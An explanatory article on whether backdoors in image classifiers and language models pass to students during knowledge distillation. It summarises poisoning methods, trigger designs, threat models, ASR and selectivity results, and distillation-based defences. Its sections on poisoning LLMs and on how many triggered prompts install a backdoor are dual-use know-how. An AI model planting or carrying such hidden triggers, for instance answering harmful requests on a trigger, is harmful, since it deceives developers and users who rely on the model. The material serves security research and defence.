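# Do backdoors survive when a poisoned model is distilled?

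## What are backdoors and distillation, and where do they meet?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. When a secret feature, called the trigger, appears in the input, the model produces an output chosen by an attacker, called the target behaviour. On other inputs, the model behaves normally. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one.

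When a teacher model has a backdoor, distillation may pass it to the student. The student trains on the teacher's outputs for a set of inputs called the transfer data, and the backdoor has an obvious effect only on inputs that contain the trigger. Whether the student acquires the backdoor therefore depends on which inputs the transfer data includes and how much of the teacher's output the student copies.

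### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard early demonstration in *BadNets* by poisoning the training data of image classifiers. In one experiment, they used a small network that reads handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, lit a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies labels of their choice (labelling a 7 as a 2, for example), and added them to the training set. To fit this mixed data during ordinary training, the network had to give the attacker's label when the pixel was lit and read digits correctly otherwise.

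They repeated this for all 90 pairs of true digit and false label. The poisoned networks gave the attacker's label on at least 99.9% of triggered images. Their error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the unpoisoned network's, so a buyer who tested one on ordinary digits would have had no reason to reject it.

The same method worked on a detector for American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and the target behaviour was to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Each of the three poisoned detectors mislabelled more than 90% of stop signs with stickers in this way. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A poisoned detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

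In language models, the trigger can be a rare word, a phrase such as "Current year: 2024", or a topic, as in a model that turns negative whenever a user mentions OpenAI. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested examples of each in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*. The target behaviour may be to answer harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse, or to refuse harmless ones. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse harmless requests with one fixed sentence. Much as with images, the attacker mixes pairs of triggered prompts and bad answers into otherwise normal fine-tuning data. Some attackers also include prompts that closely resemble the triggered ones but have normal answers, as Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*. This keeps similar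 prompts from activating the backdoor.

### Three numbers that describe a backdoor

A hypothetical sign classifier has a backdoor that makes it label any sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign. The test set has 1,000 photographs without stickers. Of these, 200 show speed-limit signs and 800 show something else.

- The classifier labels 950 of the 1,000 correctly. Its clean accuracy is 95%.
- The tester adds the sticker to the 800 other signs, and the classifier calls 720 of them speed-limit signs. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 720/800, or 90%.
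- Without the sticker, it calls 16 of those same 800 signs speed-limit signs. Its false trigger rate (FTR) is 16/800, or 2%.

The 200 real speed-limit signs stay out of the last two counts because "speed limit" is the right answer for them.

ASR means little without FTR. A broken classifier that calls everything a speed-limit sign would score 100% on both, but it would have no backdoor, since the sticker would make no difference. Fu and colleagues therefore subtract FTR from ASR and call the result the conditional gap, which is 88 points in the earlier example.

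For language models, researchers must also decide what counts as the target behaviour. De Muri and colleagues gave each model 300 harmful requests and had another language model judge whether the answers were harmful. Their unmodified base model gave harmful answers to about 1% of requests without a trigger, so an ASR of 1% or 2% in such a test may only reflect the background rate.

### What the student copies

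The modern form of distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. A function called the softmax then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so unlikely classes get a larger share. Suppose a teacher produces the logits 6, 2 and 0 for an image of a stop sign. At temperature 2 these become 3, 1 and 0, and their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 23.80, gives the last column below.

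| Class | Logit | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6 | 0.980 | 0.844 |
| Speed limit | 2 | 0.018 | 0.114 |
| Warning | 0 | 0.002 | 0.042 |

A plain label contains only the word "stop", while the softened row also shows that this sign looks more like a speed-limit sign than a warning sign, in numbers large enough to influence training. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a far larger one than it gives "carrot".

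The usual loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, mixes the true label $y$ with the teacher's softened probabilities. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's, it reads:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p(1)\big) + \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(T)\,\|\,p(T)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i q_i \ln(q_i/p_i)$, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the teacher counts against the label. The factor $T^2$ is there because the gradients from softened targets shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, and without it every change of temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. (Hinton and colleagues wrote the teacher's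 term as a cross-entropy. It differs from the KL divergence only by a quantity that does not depend on the student, so training proceeds identically.)

In the same example, suppose the student's logits for the sign are 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 2 its probabilities are 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122, and the divergence from the teacher's row is about 0.20, or 0.80 when multiplied by $T^2$. At temperature 1 the student gives "stop" a probability of 0.705, so the cross-entropy is 0.35. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the loss is about 0.57. These settings are realistic, since *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), a study of backdoors in distilled language models, also uses an equal mixture and a temperature of 2.

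Soft targets can teach a student a lot, even about classes missing from its training data. In Hinton and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large network's soft targets, its errors fell to 74. They then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. The student still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly, after they corrected its tendency to score that class too low.

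That result shows that a student can learn more than its transfer data explicitly displays, but it doesn't settle whether backdoors survive distillation. A teacher's outputs on 2s and 8s contain plenty of hints about 3s, whereas an attacker designs a backdoor to leave as little trace as possible in the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs.

### Four ways to distil a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and choosing each token is a classification over the whole vocabulary. Several methods turn these classifications into a training signal.

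**Logit distillation**, as *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes it, applies the KL term at each position of a fixed text and averages over positions. The student receives the teacher's probability for every possible next token, including tokens that do not appear in the text. This requires access to those probabilities and matching vocabularies. Output sizes can differ even between closely related models. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in *Inherited or Learned?* has 64 more output slots than its 1-billion-parameter student, so the experimenters had to renormalise the teacher's probabilities over the shared slots.

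**Sequence distillation** needs only the teacher's text. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced it for machine translation. A trained teacher translates the training sentences, and the student is then trained on those translations as if they were ordinary data. This discards much of the teacher's distribution. In the paper's German–English experiments, the single translation picked by the search held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability.

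In **on-policy distillation**, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* because older methods train the student only on text it didn't write. The student therefore doesn't learn to continue from its own mistakes, and an early mistake at run time can spoil everything after it.

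Implementations differ in the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL, which puts the teacher's distribution first as in the formula above, pushes the student to cover every token to which the teacher assigns non-negligible probability. Reverse KL, which Fu and colleagues use in their backdoor experiments, lets the student concentrate on the teacher's most probable tokens.

**Feature-based distillation** trains the student to match the teacher's internal activations, either instead of its outputs or in addition to them. It requires full access to the teacher's internals. *Token Distillation* (2025), for example, fits the embeddings of new tokens by minimising the squared difference between hidden states.

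### Copying a suspect model and repairing one

The word "distillation" also covers two operations with opposite starting points, and claims about backdoors often fail to say which one they concern.

In copying, the suspect model is the teacher. The developer trains a fresh student, whose starting weights do not come from the backdoored model, and then discards the teacher. The student starts without the backdoor and can acquire it only through the training signal. The common view that distillation removes backdoors is based on this operation.

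In repair, the suspect model is the student. It starts with its existing weights, including the backdoor, and is trained further with guidance from a cleaner teacher to try to weaken the backdoor. Neural attention distillation is an example of this approach for image classifiers.

The difference matters because a backdoor in a model's weights can survive substantial retraining on clean data. Gu and colleagues adapted their poisoned detector for American signs to Swedish ones by retraining only its final layers, from scratch, on clean images. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% when the trigger sticker was present. An unpoisoned network retrained the same way dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2% when the trigger was added. The neurons that had responded to the sticker in the original poisoned network still did so after retraining.

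That experiment involved no distillation, so it isn't evidence of how well a teacher's guidance works. It does show that what needs proving depends on whether the model starts with a backdoor. Training would have to add a backdoor to a fresh student but remove one from a model under repair. Success at copying is therefore poor evidence about repair, and vice versa.

### Where teachers come from, and who may be dishonest

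Distillation is now a routine part of building open models, whose weights anyone can download. Google DeepMind used it to train the Gemma 3 family, which ranges from 1 to 27 billion parameters (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-stage process for the six smaller Qwen3 models. They first train on text from larger models, then go through on-policy distillation with one of two large Qwen3 models as teacher. This took a tenth of the computing time of the flagship models' full training. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same process for models that also handle images.

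The Qwen developers built their own teachers and know their history. A smaller team that follows the recipe will often download a teacher from a platform where anyone can upload a model, or pay for access to one through an interface. As Fu and colleagues point out, such users cannot easily check whether a teacher contains hidden conditional behaviour. They usually rely on benchmark scores, and a backdoored model can be designed to score well.

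How much danger this creates depends on what the attacker controls, and the experiments in this field make three different assumptions.

**The attacker controls only the teacher.** The attacker uploads a backdoored model, and the user chooses the transfer data and runs the distillation. De Muri and colleagues make this assumption, but they add that the attacker can often guess the data in advance, since many users rely on the same few public collections, such as the instruction dataset Alpaca. The attacker can then choose a trigger that suits the data.

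**The teacher is backdoored, and some of the transfer inputs contain the trigger.** These prompts are a small share of the total and may come from a dataset that the teacher's publisher offered alongside the model. The attacker supplies no bad answers, because the teacher provides the harmful signal during training. The prompts are hard to spot by eye. In an example from Fu and colleagues, the trigger is the word "procure" in a question where most people would write "order".

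**Only the transfer data is poisoned.** The teacher is clean, but the attacker has tampered with the examples, much as in *BadNets*. If the examples come with labels, a false label enters through the cross-entropy term of the loss, while the teacher's probabilities favor the correct class, so the outcome depends partly on $\alpha$. If the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, it never sees a false label. A clean teacher will normally still classify a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign, so the attacker would have to find inputs that the teacher itself gets wrong.

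## Does an ordinary backdoor pass to a student trained on clean inputs?

Several research groups have distilled a fresh student from a backdoored teacher on inputs without the trigger, then tested the student on inputs with it. With ordinary triggers, the backdoor was gone or too weak to distinguish from normal errors in these tests.

### Why an absent trigger has no effect on training

The distillation loss measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's only on the transfer inputs. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, the loss is the same whether or not the student would follow the hidden rule, so training doesn't push the student towards that rule.

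If a clean teacher and a backdoored teacher give identical outputs on every transfer input, students distilled from them with the same starting weights and the same order of examples will receive the same gradients at every step. The two students therefore end up identical, so the backdoored teacher's student cannot have learned a backdoor that the other student lacks.

For the student not to inherit the backdoor, the transfer data must not contain the trigger, and the backdoor must not change the teacher's outputs on clean inputs. The second condition usually holds only approximately, because the teacher's full output probabilities on clean prompts can contain traces of the backdoor.

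A small linear model shows the mechanism. The number $x$ stands for the ordinary content of an input, and $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The teacher computes $y = x + 5t$, so the trigger adds 5 to its output. The student computes $\hat y = ax + bt$ and has to learn the weights $a$ and $b$. With the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat y - y)^2$, the gradients are:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (\hat y - y)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (\hat y - y)\,t$$

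On clean inputs, $t = 0$, so the gradient on $b$ is zero however large the student's error is. The gradient on $a$ becomes $(a-1)x^2$, which moves $a$ towards 1. After training, the student matches the teacher on every clean input, but $b$ still has its starting value.

| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Output for $x=2$, no trigger | Output for $x=2$, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
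| Fresh student, $b$ starts at 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Student that starts from the teacher's weights | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Both students have a loss of zero and would pass any test on clean inputs. They differ only in the starting value of $b$, which is what distinguishes copying from repair.

A real fresh network starts with small random weights. If $b$ began at 0.1, it would stay at 0.1. Clean inputs don't teach a student to ignore the trigger, and its response to the trigger simply stays as it was. (Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It would slowly wear down the 5 in the last row.)

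### What the linear model leaves out

The linear model has a separate weight for the trigger, but in a real network, clean and triggered inputs pass through the same layers and share many features. We can imitate this by replacing the student's second input with $s = x + t$, which responds to both ordinary content and the trigger. The student now computes $\hat y = ax + cs$. On clean inputs $s$ equals $x$, so training only requires that $a + c = 1$. If both weights start at 0, they receive the same gradient and both end at 0.5. For $x = 2$ with the trigger, this student outputs 2.5 instead of 2.

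The student now reacts to a trigger that it never saw, but the teacher's 5 did not cause this reaction, because a clean teacher would have produced exactly the same student. Shared features can make a student's response to the trigger unpredictable, but the student can learn the teacher's particular rule only if that rule also affects the teacher's outputs on clean inputs. Ordinary knowledge often affects those outputs, which is how the student in Hinton and colleagues' experiment could recognise 3s without having seen one.

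Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, measured how much a network uses the parts behind its backdoor when processing clean images. They tested four standard image backdoors on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each backdoor, they found the four channels (feature detectors in a layer) that added most to the target class's score on triggered images. They then ran 20,000 clean photographs through the network and ranked those channels' contributions against those of ordinary channels.

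The backdoor channels ranked at about the 20th percentile for two of the backdoors, the 10th for a third and below the 1st for the fourth. Clean images therefore use these channels, but much less than they use most others. The separate trigger weight in the linear model is a simplification, but a reasonable one.

### An early defence based on the same argument

Yoshida and Fujino (2020), in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, proposed an early defence based on this argument. A user with a backdoored image classifier distils a new classifier from it using clean, unlabelled images. Because these images don't activate the backdoor, the new classifier should learn only the normal behaviour. In their experiments, it performed as well as a model that had no backdoor.

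The conference paper *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2020) describes a second step, in which the user runs both classifiers on the original training set and looks for images they label differently. Suppose an attacker had put a sticker on a stop sign and labelled it as a speed-limit sign. The old classifier would repeat the false label and the new one would label the image a stop sign, so the user would flag the image as probably poisoned. The work was also presented at a computer security workshop under the title *Disabling Backdoor and Identifying Poison Data by using Knowledge Distillation* (2020).

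The second step works only if the first succeeds. A student that learned the backdoor would agree with its teacher on the poisoned images, so comparing the two would not reveal those images. False alarms are also likely, because a student and its teacher will disagree on some clean images.

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) extended this idea in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*. They still used clean, unlabelled images but started the student from a mixture of the teacher's weights and random ones. The teacher's weights preserve useful knowledge, while the random ones break the link between trigger and target class. In the linear model, this would amount to resetting $b$, which training on clean inputs can't change. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the ASR of a BadNets backdoor fell from 99.93% to 3.00%, while clean accuracy dropped by only 0.6 percentage points.

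Such results gave distillation a reputation as a defence. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, tested this defence before attacking it. Their backdoored teacher had an ASR of 99.8%. After standard distillation on clean images, the student's ASR was 0.2%, and its clean accuracy was 92.54%, compared with 93.86% for the teacher.

### Four image backdoors on ImageNet

Lee and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a larger scale. Their four backdoors use very different triggers:

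- **BadNets** pastes a small fixed pattern onto the image.
- **Blend** lays a semi-transparent pattern over the whole image.
- **Refool** adds what looks like a reflection.
- **WaNet** warps the image slightly, in a way that depends on its content.

They distilled each backdoored teacher on clean ImageNet photographs for 100 passes through the data, with a temperature of 4 and a weight of 0.7 on the teacher's term in the loss. In one set of experiments, the teacher was ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, and the student was the 18-layer ResNet18. In the other, the teacher was ResNet18 and the student was a version of it with half as many channels. The table gives the ASR of each model.

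| Backdoor | ResNet50 teacher | ResNet18 student | ResNet18 teacher | Half-width ResNet18 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.11% | 0.11% | 99.00% | 0.12% |
| Refool | 97.73% | 0.80% | 96.37% | 0.98% |
| WaNet | 99.98% | 0.09% | 98.25% | 0.58% |
| Blend | 99.89% | 0.10% | 99.64% | 0.12% |

The students hadn't simply failed to learn. Their clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of that of students with a clean teacher.

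A trigger that does nothing would also have an ASR of about 0.1%, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and an ordinary classifier assigns roughly one image in a thousand to any given class. By that standard, the BadNets and Blend backdoors disappeared completely.

The results for the Refool students are less clear. Their ASR is eight to ten times the expected background, and the smaller WaNet student's ASR is also elevated, at 0.58%. Lee and colleagues don't report how often a clean teacher's student puts the same altered images in the target class, so the excess could be a faint remnant of the backdoor or just mistakes that any classifier makes on warped images or images with reflections. The channel measurements don't settle this. Refool's channels contributed less on clean images than BadNets' channels did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if shared features had carried the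 backdoor across. In any case, attacks on these students would fail at least 99% of the time.

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to what they call support mismatch, meaning that triggered inputs have almost no chance of occurring in the transfer data. Two results favor this explanation. Four dissimilar triggers failed in the same way, so the trigger's shape is unlikely to be the cause. The same training also passed on a backdoor that Lee and colleagues had tied to patterns already common in clean photographs, with an ASR above 94%, so the students were capable of learning one.

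### Six backdoors in Llama 2

De Muri and colleagues ran the corresponding test on six backdoored versions of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. Five came from a public benchmark called BackdoorLLM. The sixth, RLHF-p, came from researchers who had planted its backdoor by poisoning the human feedback used in training. In all six, the target behaviour was answering harmful requests.

Each student began as an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which already refused most such requests. It then learned from its teacher by logit distillation on the Alpaca instructions. In the table, the gap is ASR minus FTR, in percentage points.

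| Backdoor | Trigger | Teacher ASR | Teacher gap | Student ASR | Student gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | "BadMagic" | 23.3% | 20.6 | 0.7% | −2.3 |
| MTBA | any of "BadMagic", "OpenAI", "2024" | 10.3% | 5.3 | 4.3% | 0.0 |
| CTBA | all three of those together | 36.7% | 31.4 | 3.7% | −0.6 |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 16.3 | 5.7% | 2.0 |
| VPI | "Discussing OpenAI" | 19.3% | 16.0 | 5.0% | 3.0 |
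| RLHF-p | "SUDO" | 93.3% | 80.6 | 2.0% | 0.7 |

Every student had an ASR below 6%, and in three of the six, the trigger did not make harmful answers more common. The largest increase was 3 percentage points, for VPI. On a test of 300 requests, that is about nine answers, too few to distinguish a weak backdoor from chance.

These results are weaker evidence than the ones on ImageNet because most of the teachers had weak backdoors. In five of them, the trigger worked on fewer than 37% of requests. We can learn almost nothing about distillation from the MTBA row because the teacher's gap was only 5.3 points. A student that kept half of that backdoor would have had a gap of less than 3 points, which the test could easily have missed.

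RLHF-p is the best of the six tests. Its teacher had a gap of 80.6 points, so even a small fraction of the backdoor would have been visible in the student, whose gap was 0.7 points.

There is also a sign that the RLHF-p student copied its teacher. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the unmodified Llama 2 model scored 0.46 and the RLHF-p teacher scored 0.38. The student started as the unmodified model and also ended at 0.38, so it appears to have picked up the teacher's weakness but not the backdoor. The other five students and their teachers all scored about the same as the unmodified model, so these scores don't show how much those students learned.

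De Muri and colleagues attribute the failure to the rarity of the triggers, whose words appear in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or not at all. But 1% of Alpaca's 52,000 instructions is still about 500 prompts, so the transfer data may have contained some trigger words. Even so, Alpaca consists mainly of harmless requests, which the model would answer anyway, so a backdoor that makes it answer harmful requests has little visible effect on them. The student therefore lacked examples of harmful requests as well as of the trigger.

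### A known trigger and an unknown one

None of these backdoors was designed to survive distillation. An attacker normally wants a trigger that rarely occurs by accident, because a backdoor that activates in normal use is easy to discover. That rarity also keeps the trigger out of the transfer data. An attacker who expects distillation can choose differently, and Jha and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and De Muri and colleagues all went on to build backdoors that reach students through clean inputs. All three groups warn against relying on distillation for protection.

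The experimenters also knew which trigger to test. Someone who has planted a backdoor that responds to a sticker can add the sticker to a thousand images and count the errors, but a developer who downloads a teacher doesn't know what to add. Suppose the teacher has two backdoors, one triggered by a sticker that is absent from the transfer data and one triggered by a kind of background that is common in it. The student might have an ASR of 0.1% on the sticker and still have learned to respond to the background.

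A small test can miss a weak backdoor even when it uses the right trigger. If none of 300 triggered prompts produces the target behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't search for it, so it is hard to guarantee that the transfer data is clean. An odd trigger word such as "BadMagic" might stand out, but a mention of OpenAI would not. Manipulated transfer data can give a student a backdoor even when the teacher is clean, as Ma (2025) showed with images in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*.

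## What happens when some of the student's training inputs contain the trigger?

A backdoor with a rare trigger seldom passes to the student when the transfer data doesn't contain the trigger. But developers often gather prompts from many sources, and a few of those prompts may contain it. The teacher then answers those prompts with the backdoor's target behaviour, and the student trains on the answers.

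Sumit, Rahman and colleagues tested this case in *Inherited or Learned?*. Most of their student models acquired a backdoor, but it often responded to different inputs than the teacher's did. In two of the three model families, students could learn a backdoor from the triggered examples without a teacher.

### One rare string in two positions

The trigger was the string "tq", and the target behaviour was to reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The experiments paired a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher with a 0.5-billion-parameter student, a 3-billion Llama 3.2 teacher with a 1-billion student, and a 4-billion Gemma 3 teacher with a 1-billion student.

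Each teacher acquired its backdoor through fine-tuning on 2,000 instructions, 200 of which contained "tq" and had the refusal as their answer. The string appeared at a random word boundary for half of the teachers and at the end of the instruction for the other half. Three teachers for each combination of family and placement gave 18 teacher–student pairs.

The students trained on the teacher's answers to 3,000 other prompts. Of these prompts, 150 (5%) contained the trigger, placed in the same way as in the teacher's training.

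To test a model, Sumit and colleagues took 120 new instructions and made eight versions of each. One version contained "tq", six contained a control string such as "zx" or "qv" in the same place, and one had nothing added. They counted an answer as a refusal only if it began with the exact target sentence.

The control strings show whether a model responds to the trigger itself or to any odd string. The measure for this is selectivity:

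$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

Selectivity is $A$, the refusal rate with the trigger, minus the average of $C_j$, the refusal rate with control string $j$. Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused 96% of instructions containing "tq" and, on average, 51% of those containing a control string, a selectivity of 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. Their students refused 16% with "tq" and an average of 19% with a control string, a selectivity of −0.03, so "tq" had no more effect on them than the control strings did.

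Comparing ASR with FTR can't reveal whether a backdoor responds only to its trigger. Qwen teachers with an appended trigger refused 99.5% of instructions with "tq" and 0.3% of unaltered ones, but they also refused 99% of instructions that ended in a control string, so their selectivity was only 0.005. They had learned to refuse after almost any stray pair of letters.

### Lost, broader or sharper

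The table gives averages over the three pairs in each condition.

| Family and placement | Teacher, trigger | Teacher, controls | Student, trigger | Student, controls | Teacher $S$ | Student $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3% | 51.4% | 16.1% | 18.6% | 0.450 | −0.026 |
| Llama, random | 99.5% | 38.3% | 47.4% | 28.4% | 0.612 | 0.190 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9% | 14.1% | 79.2% | 25.5% | 0.858 | 0.537 |
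| Qwen, appended | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 43.7% | 0.005 | 0.513 |
| Llama, appended | 100% | 70.6% | 96.9% | 5.8% | 0.294 | 0.910 |
| Gemma, appended | 99.7% | 13.1% | 97.4% | 16.9% | 0.866 | 0.805 |

All nine students were less selective than their teachers when the triggers were placed randomly. With appended triggers, all six Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers, while the Gemma students differed little from theirs. Two of the Gemma students were less selective by about 0.13, and the third was more selective by 0.08. When the experimenters distilled two more students from each Qwen and Llama teacher, changing which prompts contained the trigger, every result went in the same direction as before.

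In the Qwen students with a random trigger, selectivity fell because the backdoor failed to transfer. The students instead learned to refuse more often in general, whether or not the trigger was present. They refused about as often on "tq" as on the controls, and they refused 12% of unaltered instructions, compared with 2% for their teachers.

The backdoor transferred to the Gemma students with a random trigger and became broader. They still refused 79% of instructions with "tq", and their refusal rate on control strings rose from 14% to 26%. The Llama students had a weaker but still detectable response to the trigger.

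A more selective backdoor is harder for the developer to find through testing. The appended-trigger Llama students refused 97% of instructions with "tq", 6% with a control string and 0.1% with nothing added. Their teachers had refused 71% of instructions with a control string, so a tester trying random endings would have noticed the teachers' backdoor much sooner than the students'.

The Qwen experiments also included a longer trigger, the appended sentence "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." All three students still refused at least 95% of the time when it was present, but they also refused more instructions without it than their teachers did. Most of these extra refusals were of instructions that included an ordinary request about the reply, such as a request for a clear explanation. The students refused about 27% of such instructions, compared with about 7% for the teachers.

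### What the teacher contributes

A student can learn to refuse on "tq" by copying the teacher or by training on 150 triggered prompts that all have the same answer. To separate these explanations, Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same 3,000 prompts without a teacher. They paired the 150 triggered prompts with the refusal and the other 2,850 with human-written answers.

In two conditions, they also trained text-only students on the teacher's answers without its probabilities. This method, called sequence distillation, shows how much of the teacher's influence comes through its text. The table compares the selectivity of all three kinds of student.

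| Family and placement | Full distillation | Teacher's text only | No teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, appended | 0.513 | 0.398 | 0.013 |
| Llama, appended | 0.910 | not tested | 0.886 |
| Gemma, appended | 0.805 | not tested | 0.771 |
| Qwen, random | −0.026 | not tested | −0.012 |
| Llama, random | 0.190 | 0.108 | 0.030 |
| Gemma, random | 0.537 | not tested | 0.098 |

Llama and Gemma learned the appended backdoor almost as well without a teacher. This helps explain why the distilled Llama students all ended up with a selectivity of about 0.91, although their teachers ranged from 0.09 to 0.61. The teachers may still have influenced those students, since the teachers' probabilities and the triggered examples both favored a refusal. But the examples were enough to install the backdoor, so an attacker who can insert 150 complete prompt–answer pairs doesn't need a backdoored teacher, and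 a developer who checks only the teacher would miss the attack.

The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student did need its teacher. Without one, it refused only about 10% of instructions with an appended "tq", roughly the same as with a control string. This may be because the student is so small, but the model families also differ in their pretraining and in the size gap between teacher and student, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the student's size.

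The teacher also mattered for randomly placed triggers in Llama and Gemma. Sumit and colleagues suggest that an appended trigger is easier to learn because it is always in the same position, whereas a randomly placed one appears in 150 different contexts. They note that their design doesn't establish this explanation.

### Why ordinary answers matter

The text-only Qwen students refused 62% of instructions with "tq" appended, compared with about 10% for the no-teacher students and 95% after full distillation. The text-only and no-teacher students were trained on the same refusal for the same 150 triggered prompts, so the large difference between them must come from the answers to the 2,850 ordinary prompts, which contained neither the trigger nor the target behaviour.

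One possible reason is that text from a larger model of the same family is easier for a student to imitate than human writing. The average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teacher's text and 1.9 to 2.1 on the human answers. If the ordinary answers take up less of a small student's capacity, more may be left for the triggered ones. The experimenters have not tested this directly by rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style and training again.

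There is separate evidence that clean examples can help a model learn a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled only 9.8% of them as 7.

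Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that figure to 60.5%. In the original data, the digits 0 to 4 always came with the patch, so the classifier could associate the label 7 with their shapes, the patch or both. The clean images showed the same shapes with different labels, which left the patch as the better predictor. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure to 6.2%.

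These results show that the number of poisoned examples isn't enough to predict what a model will learn from them. They don't directly explain the Qwen experiment, because all the Qwen students had plenty of clean examples and only the wording of the answers differed.

### Where the trigger works

Sumit and colleagues also tested each model with the trigger in the position its training hadn't used. The Qwen and Llama teachers with an appended trigger hardly responded when "tq" appeared in the middle of an instruction. The Gemma teachers had also seen the string only at the end, but they refused 44%, 84% and 89% of such instructions.

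Their students did not acquire this wider response. They refused 85% to 88% of instructions with "tq" at the end and only 10% to 14% with it in the middle. Gemma students trained without a teacher refused 77% to 79% with it at the end and 11% to 12% with it in the middle. But distilled Gemma students whose training prompts had the trigger in random places refused about 80% of the time with it in either position.

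These students learned to respond to "tq" where they had seen it, and the teacher's ability to recognise it elsewhere had almost no influence on them. The transfer data didn't contain "tq" in the middle, so in that position it was in effect a different trigger, and the earlier argument about absent triggers applies.

A developer who tested the Gemma students only with "tq" in the middle could easily conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor. The researchers therefore recommend that auditors test the trigger in several positions.

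### How many triggered prompts are enough?

The main experiments all used 150 triggered prompts. Sumit and colleagues repeated the Qwen distillation with different numbers of them, keeping the total at 3,000 prompts. The table gives the students' refusal rates.

| Triggered prompts | Appended, trigger | Appended, controls | Random, trigger | Random, controls | Random, nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
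| 0 (0%) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 60 (2%) | 7.0% | 6.3% | 7.2% | 7.9% | 5.4% |
| 150 (5%) | 95.0% | 43.7% | 16.1% | 18.6% | 12.0% |
| 300 (10%) | 97.9% | 44.4% | 34.9% | 34.3% | 19.7% |

When the trigger was appended, the backdoor appeared abruptly somewhere between 60 and 150 triggered prompts, and doubling the number from 150 to 300 made little difference. When the trigger was placed randomly, more triggered prompts made the student refuse more often overall, but it never learned to distinguish "tq" from other strings. The regulatory sentence already had some effect at 60 triggered prompts, with the student refusing 33% of instructions that contained it and 20% of those with a control sentence.

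When none of the student's training prompts contained the trigger, selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero in all three families and for both placements. This agrees with De Muri and colleagues' results for other rare triggers.

Because the total number of prompts never changed, these experiments can't show whether the threshold is a number of triggered prompts, between 60 and 150, or a share of the data, between 2% and 5%. If a developer has 300,000 prompts, an attacker would need more than 6,000 triggered prompts if the share matters, but 150 (0.05%) might be enough if the number matters.

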